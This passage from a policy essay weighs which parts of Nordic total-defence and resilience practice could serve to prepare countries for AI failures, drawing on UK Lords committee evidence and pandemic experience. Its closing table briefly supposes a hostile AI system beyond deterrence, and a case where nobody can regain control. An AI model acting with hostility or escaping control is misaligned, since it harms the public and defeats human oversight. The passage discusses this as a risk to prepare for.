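Trust is a more serious obstacle, because a country needs people to believe warnings and accept inconvenient orders. Lord Farmer quoted the Swedish ambassador's definition of resilience, which includes "trust in institutions", and doubted that Britain met it. The Lords committee agreed that trust in central government was low. Lord Harris understood from the Nordic ambassadors' evidence that their governments work hard to keep the public's trust.

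These judgements by politicians and officials don't establish that trust causes people to prepare, and the Danish gap between knowing the official advice and following it suggests that it doesn't. Britons seem to have a similar problem. Baroness Coussins, who chaired the Lords committee, cites a survey in which most adults expected emergencies to become more common but considered themselves only slightly prepared or not at all. Driscoll (2026), an educated commentator with a keen interest in the subject, recalls in *Action stations* buying batteries and candles when Russia put its nuclear forces on alert in 2022 and then getting no further, much like the Swedes who kept putting it off.

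The committee believes the public would respond to honesty about threats with trust rather than alarm. But Sweden's 2018 brochure did not noticeably raise trust in the authorities. Honesty may still be right, but a government shouldn't expect one mailing to restore trust. Fiona Hill, who founded the Future Resilience Forum, told the committee that when the government asks people to prepare, they will naturally ask what it has done itself.

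High trust may also make AI mistakes slower to detect. If people assume a benefits office is competent, they may accept a wrong rejection instead of appealing, and the office would take longer to notice that thousands of others had received the same one. This is a guess, but it is another reason for Nordic offices to check samples of decisions by hand instead of waiting for complaints.

#### Replacing goodwill with law

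Countries with less trust can rely more on legal duties. The Lords committee would legally require companies and public bodies to run routine stress tests, which goes further than the voluntary exercises in Finland's pools. UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026) lists other recommendations, including statutory duties for businesses essential to national resilience and arrangements for backup communications.

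Law is also slow to make. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill had been in development for more than five years when the committee reported, and the committee said the government's legislation was not keeping pace (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). A law that specified a result, such as operating for fourteen days without AI, would stay useful for longer than one that named particular technologies.

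The UK has made some progress without new laws. The UK Government (2026) has introduced five Chief Resilience Officers in a pilot programme for local resilience forums. It has also launched a campaign, Be Ready, that advises households to keep three days of supplies. *Are we ready?* (Williams, 2026) reports some scepticism about the campaign but also a rise in sales. Higher sales are better evidence than stated intentions, although they don't show whether the buyers already had enough supplies.

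### How the model worked at home

No Nordic country has had to use total defence in a war on its own soil since the Second World War, so the pandemic was the closest they have come to a full test. Ravanti told the joint committee that Finns think of themselves as a "superpower of resilience", but that no single body had the authority to act during COVID-19. At least five ministers in a row appeared on television to explain decisions, which he called "somewhat painful". In October 2025 Finland was studying whether to create such a body under the prime minister's office, which would require a small change to the constitution.

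The difficulty arose from the principle that each authority keeps its normal task in a crisis, one of the main things someone planning for AI failures would borrow. An AI failure that hit banks, hospitals and tax records might well produce the same row of ministers. Ravanti's account deserves weight because he was criticising his own country's system. It supports naming one lead agency in advance for failures that affect several sectors.

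In Estonia, by contrast, Rebo said a law designed for war had put the prime minister in charge, with strong regional commands, and other agencies and volunteers then supported the health agency. He said joint planning had also taught the agencies what each could contribute. He was praising his own side, and Estonia has far fewer people than Finland, but his example shows that a country can combine central leadership with whole-of-society preparation.

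Sweden's missing stocks of protective equipment reflect its decision to dismantle total defence more than how the system performs when it works as intended. Sweden's official inquiry, the Corona Commission, also found a separate failure of leadership, concluding in 2022 that the government should have taken charge from the start and acted sooner. Finland lacked a central body. Britain had the opposite problem, with emergency planning structures that its COVID-19 inquiry described as "labyrinthine in their complexity", as Coussins recalls.

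Narrow fallbacks have worked better. Denmark's offline card payments, which worked in many grocery shops during the May 2026 outage, had one function, a defined duration and an agreed rule about who would bear the losses. In the pandemic, governments had to make hundreds of decisions that nobody had written down in advance. Nordic practice is therefore a safer guide to keeping a specified service running than to leading a whole government through an unfamiliar crisis.

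### When ordinary life becomes defence

Ljungkvist is concerned about the effect of constant readiness on a democracy. Swedish officials have presented the country as under hybrid attack every day, so total defence now applies in peacetime too. It asks all citizens to be vigilant, well informed and ready to resist at any time, while controlling their fear. She calls this the "martialisation" of civilian life, because it expects civilians to adopt some of the ideals of soldiers, and argues that it threatens civil liberties.

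Ljungkvist cites a study of Czechia by Jakub Eberle and Jan Daniel, who found that the language of hybrid war had spread to arguments about migration and same-sex marriage. She analyses the reasoning behind Swedish policy rather than its effects on people, so her article identifies a danger without measuring its extent.

Much of the preparation for AI failures doesn't turn civilians into soldiers or require them to suspect anyone. A pharmacist, for example, might practise taking orders by telephone. But AI failures have no equivalent of a peace treaty, so the readiness would never end. The ease of producing fake messages could also become an excuse for permanently monitoring what people write.

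The worst mistake would be to treat complaints as hostile influence. Suppose claimants warn each other online that a benefits system is rejecting valid applications. An official trained to look for foreign disinformation might try to suppress the rumour, even though it was the first sign of an error affecting thousands of people. Benefits offices should check such claims against a sample of real decisions before anyone calls them false.

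Paasonen and Widlund note that Finland's 2025 strategy bases its crisis response on values such as democracy, the rule of law and openness. For AI, the practical way to respect these values is to put most duties on organisations, ask citizens for only a few simple things and let emergency restrictions expire unless parliament renews them.

### Which elements transfer

| Element of the Nordic model | Verdict | Reason or necessary change |
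|---|---|---|
| Vital functions with a two-week target | Transfers | People need medicine and money whatever the cause |
| Local fallbacks and timed exercises | Transfers | Staff can start without knowing who or what is responsible |
| Cooperation with domestic companies | Transfers | The same firms run the services in any crisis, although foreign AI providers remain harder to bind |
| Leadership by the competent authority | Needs change | Failures across several sectors need one lead agency, named in advance |
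| Mobilisation after a warning | Needs change | Local staff and automatic cut-offs have to act first |
| Help from neighbours | Needs change | Neighbours should not all depend on the same AI provider |
| Emergency powers that an event triggers | Needs change | Annual tests have to reveal slow growth in dependence |
| Voluntary work based on trust | Needs change | Larger or less trusting countries need more legal duties |
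| Deterrence | Fails for accidents | It may work on states, but its effect on a hostile AI system is conjecture |
| Defence at the border | Fails | A country can disconnect its own services but cannot stop a model running abroad |
| Recovery as the final safeguard | Fails for the worst outcomes | Only prevention helps if nobody can regain control |
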